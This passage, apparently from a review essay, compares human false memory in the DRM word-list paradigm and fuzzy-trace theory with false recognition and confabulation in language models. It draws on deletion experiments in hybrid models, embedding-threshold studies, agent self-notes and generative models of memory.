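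The larger figures have two problems. First, the model answered all the test questions in one growing context, and its false acceptances rose from 12.7% early in the test to 64.9% at the end. Each question about a false pair added that pair to the context, so the test itself may have caused some of the errors. The questions came in random order, though, so this can't explain the difference between items with few and many statements. Second, 20 objects and 20 locations make only 400 pairs, which is how many the model had studied at the highest level. If the researchers drew the recombined pairs from the same items, no false pairs were left, and if they used other items, the 52.5% isn't comparable with the lower figures. But the increase began at three statements per item, so it doesn't depend only on the highest level.

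Recombination is worth studying because many fabrications pair real things wrongly. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that other people wrote.

### Removing the exact words

In fuzzy-trace theory, verbatim traces can protect people from false recognition. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did something like deleting those traces from a model, which researchers can't do with a person.

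Most language models use attention to consult a stored record of every earlier token. A *hybrid* model also keeps a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size summary that it updates as it reads. The researchers had hybrid models read lists of eight to ten words, deleted either the stored record or the recurrent state, and asked whether a specific word, such as "sleep", was in the list.

| | Lures accepted, both records | Lures accepted, summary only | Unrelated words accepted, summary only | List words accepted, summary only |
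|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0% | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0% | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0% | 29% | 1% | 48% |
| Falcon-H1 3B | 0% | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 0% | 99% | 18% | 99% |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 0% | 72% | 0% | 100% |

With both records, no model accepted any lures. With only the summary, several models accepted lures nearly as often as list words and far more often than unrelated words, as people do. The summary was almost useless for exact retrieval. When the researchers put a small dictionary in the context and asked for the value under one key, models with only the summary never answered correctly.

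Deleting the summary instead, and keeping only the token record, gave less consistent results. Three of the smaller models accepted between 0% and 5% of the lures. But Falcon-H1 7B accepted 60% of the lures and 56% of the unrelated words, so the deletion seems to have made it more likely to answer "yes" in general.

Afendulev and colleagues also found recombination errors. For example, models were asked whether a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight" had included "sunlight". With only the summary, Qwen3.5 4B accepted 32% of such words. When the list contained only one of the two parts, it accepted 18% or 5%, depending on which part. The rate for both parts was therefore higher than the two single-part rates combined, and the same was true for Qwen3.5 9B and Falcon-H1 3B. This suggests that the summary preserves parts of words better than it preserves which parts belonged together.

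Deleting a record puts the model in a state that never occurs in training, and this could cause some of the errors. To address this, the researchers combined the token record of one text with the summary of another, leaving both intact. The model's answer took its facts from the first text and its language from the second, which confirms that the two records have different roles. The researchers did not repeat the word-list test with this method.

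It is also unclear whether the summary holds a gist or a set of associations, the same question psychologists disagree about. The lists for "army" and "black" would help answer it, because they differ greatly in gist strength but hardly in association. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that exact memory blocks false recognition in a language model, since the same model went from accepting most lures to accepting none.

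### Exact records of false statements

Some AI agents keep notes about their failures and read them before the next attempt. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) use "memory confabulation" for cases where these notes are wrong and the agent keeps relying on them. They examined logs of a GPT-3.5 agent doing household tasks in a simulated home. One task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of the agent's notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the correct task appeared again at the start of every attempt.

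In 16 of the 50 tasks on which the agent wrote notes, at least half of the later notes nearly repeated earlier ones. When the researchers deleted the notes before each attempt, the agent solved two of these tasks on its first try, compared with seven and eight attempts when it kept its notes. It still failed the other 14 after ten attempts without notes, so false notes were not its main difficulty on those tasks.

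This is close to the opposite of the DRM illusion, because the agent reads its note word for word and the note itself is false. A better human parallel is Schooler's example of a witness who hears misinformation about an accident.

### A match with people that depends on a threshold

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, argue that false memories arise in any system that stores information by meaning. They used an *embedding model*, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They embedded the words of 24 DRM lists and counted a test word as "remembered" if its similarity to the stored words was above a threshold. The system accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%). They compare this with a human rate of about 55% and say they tuned nothing to get the match.

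They tried thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and chose 0.82, at which the system accepted no unrelated words. This criterion doesn't use the human lure rate, so they didn't fit the result to that rate directly. But the result depends heavily on the exact threshold. They report similarities of 0.819 for the lure "rough", 0.821 for "sleep", 0.830 for "needle" and 0.835 for "sweet". With a threshold of 0.81 the system would accept all four, and with 0.84 it would accept none. People also accept some unrelated words, and a threshold that allowed for this would be lower and let in more lures.

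Roediger and McDermott's 55% is the rate at which students falsely recalled the lures, but the embedding system does a recognition test, on which the same students accepted 72% or 81% of them. Chang and colleagues' figure of about 60% for a larger set of lists is close to the system's 58.3%, but human rates vary too much for a near match with one of them to mean much.

More importantly, the similarities don't support the claim that lures are "geometrically indistinguishable" from studied words. Each studied word has a similarity of 1.000, apparently because it matches its own stored copy. A threshold of 0.9 would accept every studied word and reject all four of those lures. People accept lures about as often as studied words, so they can't separate the two as easily.

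*The Price of Meaning* adds a proof that in some systems no threshold can work. Suppose a system gives each word $x$ a score $f(x)$ that is linear in the word's embedding, and the lure $c$ lies exactly at a weighted average of the studied words $x_i$. Then

$$f(c)=\sum_i a_i f(x_i)\;\ge\;\min_i f(x_i)$$

where the weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to one. Any threshold low enough to accept every studied word also accepts the lure. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover a system that can compare a word with an exact copy. Barman and colleagues acknowledge this exception, which is why the proof is compatible with Qwen2.5 7B rejecting every lure when the list was in its context.

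That paper again reports a lure rate of 58.3% for the same embedding model, but at a threshold of 0.864, higher than any of the four similarities above. It compares test words with the average of the list, which may explain the higher threshold. A second embedding model, used in a memory that links similar items, accepted only 20.8% of lures. The geometry of meaning may well contribute to false memories, but the rate depends on the program and the scoring rule. This explanation would be more convincing if the lists with the highest lure similarities also produced false memories in people most often, which would be easy to check with Stadler and colleagues' norms.

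### Human memory as a generative model

Another argument for the comparison starts from theories of the human brain. In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (2024), Spens and Burgess simulate memory with two kinds of network. One represents the hippocampus, a brain region that records an event after a single exposure. This network replays its records to train a generative network, which learns what the events have in common and how to reconstruct them.

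The generative network gradually takes over from the hippocampal record. This makes memories more abstract and more useful for drawing inferences, but also more prone to distortion towards the gist. On this account, someone remembering an office long afterwards would depend mostly on a network trained on many offices, which might well add books that were not on the shelves. The same network constructs imagined scenes.

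*Optimal forgetting* reaches a similar conclusion by treating memory as compression. Memory keeps a short description of an experience and discards many details. When the person recalls the experience, a generative model can fill the gaps with likely details. People should therefore notice a change only if it alters the description. Someone who stored "the kitchen of a small flat" might not notice that the remembered kettle is the wrong colour.

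The parallel with language models is fairly close, since they are also generative networks that learn what is typical and produce likely details. Attention is a counterpart to the hippocampus, because Spens and Burgess simulate the hippocampus with a *modern Hopfield network*, and Cao and colleagues point out that attention is formally equivalent to one update of such a network. Text in the context would then correspond to the fresh record, and the weights to the generative network that takes over later.

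However, the two systems learn in different orders. In the simulated brain, the exact record comes first and trains the generative network. An ordinary chatbot doesn't train its weights on the conversation it is having, and after developers train the weights on a web page, the model has no separate record of that page to consult. A model can reproduce some passages word for word, but its weights then hold both the exact wording and the general pattern, and it is not known whether the two are as separate as fuzzy-trace theory requires.

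The parallel also depends on whether the model has learned anything about the subject. If it has never seen Ferrante's name, "Naples" corresponds to imagination in Spens and Burgess's theory, since there is no event to reconstruct. If it has read several articles about Ferrante and kept only their general content, a false detail is much more like a distorted memory.

### Predictions for facts in the weights

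Three predictions of fuzzy-trace theory could apply to what a model learns in training, but the evidence so far comes almost entirely from text in the model's context.

| Prediction | Text in the context | Facts in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weak exact memory and strong gist produce errors that fit the gist | Supported in hybrid models with only the summary | No direct test |
| Retrieving the exact memory blocks the error | Supported in hybrid models with both records | No direct test |
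| More able systems make more gist errors | Contradicted: larger models accepted fewer lures | No direct test |

*The Price of Meaning* comes closest to testing the first prediction. It groups 14,267 factual questions by how many sentences in a Wikipedia sample have a similar meaning, and tests Qwen2.5 7B on them without any supporting text. The model correctly answered 100% of questions with fewer than 50 similar sentences, 26% of those with 50 to 200, and 11% of those with more than 1,000. Barman and colleagues conclude that similar facts interfere with each other in the model's weights.

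Kaplan and colleagues' results from teaching a model about invented cities make interference plausible, but this comparison doesn't isolate it. Questions with many similar sentences may be about more obscure people or have more possible answers, and either would lower accuracy without any interference. Accuracy figures also don't show whether the wrong answers fitted the gist of anything the model had read.

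The same paper reports that in 69% of cases the model gave a wrong answer of the right category. But the question usually supplies the category, as "Where was Ferrante born?" can only be answered with a place, so these errors don't necessarily show that the model kept the gist and lost the detail.

A proper test would train a model on the equivalent of a DRM list. Researchers could invent several hundred engineers and train the model on a dozen facts about each. For half of them, the facts would all point to Chicago without naming it, such as an office on Lake Michigan and a bridge over the Illinois River. For the other half, similar facts would point to places scattered across the country. If the model's answers then placed engineers from the first group in Chicago much more often than those from the second, the error would come from the gist of what it had learned about each person. Surnames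 and professions would have to be the same in both groups, or a schema could explain the difference.

The same experiment could test the second prediction if the researchers asked the model to recite what it knows about an engineer before asking about Chicago. If exact memory works as it does in people, a model that recites the facts correctly should be less likely to add the false one. But reciting facts about Lake Michigan could also make "Chicago" more likely, just as related facts helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall a king of Nepal.

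Under fuzzy-trace theory, exact memory should also fade before gist, but O'Neill and colleagues' work on forgotten facts hints that the order may be different in the weights. Their model apparently retained the wording of many facts after it could no longer answer questions about them. Their experiment was not about gist, though, and the model had learned each fact from repetitions of a single sentence, which may favour memory for wording.

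Outside ordinary word-list tests, the evidence on ability is mixed. Among hybrid models with only the summary, the largest Qwen model accepted far fewer lures than the two smaller ones, while in the Falcon family the middle model accepted the most. Zhang and colleagues found that common facts displaced rarer ones more often in larger models, which resembles the third prediction. But the displaced fact was a separate item that shared wording with a more common one, so this was competition between facts rather than reliance on the gist of one subject.

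### Arguments about the comparison

Valerie Reyna, who developed fuzzy-trace theory with Brainerd, expects models to increasingly have false memories as people do. In *Teens, AI and the science of risky decisions*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Speaking of Psychology, she said that an early version of ChatGPT behaved like an adolescent, partly literal and partly guided by gist. Later versions seemed more adult to her, and she said "now it will probably have false memories and cognitive biases".

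Reyna's reasoning follows from the theory's account of why false memories increase with age. But the evidence she describes comes from decisions, such as whether a model's choice between a sure gain and a gamble depends on how the options are worded. *How Decision Making Develops* also concerns decisions. It compares AI with people at different ages and reports that popular models sometimes resemble immature adolescents. A model can follow the gist when it weighs a gamble and still read a word list exactly. The word-list tests go against Reyna's prediction for text in the context, but they don't settle whether it holds for facts stored in the weights.

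One of her examples suggests a more specific parallel. A junior doctor asks a patient, "Are you taking ibuprofen?", and the patient says no. A senior doctor then asks whether the patient is taking anything for pain, and the patient says yes and realises that it is ibuprofen. Reyna thinks the second question is a better cue because it matches the gist of what the patient remembers. Rewording a question can also bring out a fact stored in a language model, but the parallel is hard to confirm because the model may have guessed the right answer.

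Cao and colleagues accept that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism, since psychologists have long known that incompatible models of memory can predict the same results. GPT-4.1's few false acceptances therefore don't show that it forms gist traces. Other models' perfect scores don't rule out gist traces either, because a model that has the exact words available may never need to rely on anything else.

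*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) raises a different doubt about whether models report their own memory accurately. Psychologists identify a tip-of-the-tongue state mainly by asking people whether they are in one. The paper treats the validity of such reports from language models as an open question and tests storage separately, by giving the models the first part of a word they had failed to produce in 21 attempts. With this cue, the models produced some stored real words but almost never the made-up control words. Their behaviour can therefore resemble the human state whether or not they describe it accurately.

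The most striking feature of human false memory is that people can report remembering an experience they never had. Roediger and McDermott's students said they remembered *hearing* "sleep", which was not on the list. None of the four word-list experiments on models asked for such a report, and the answer would be hard to interpret because models are trained on many descriptions of what remembering is like. Conjoint recognition would avoid this difficulty by having the model classify words with options such as "studied" and "related". If a hybrid model with only its summary classified "sleep" as "studied" rather than "related", it would be making the error that accounts for most false recognition in adults.
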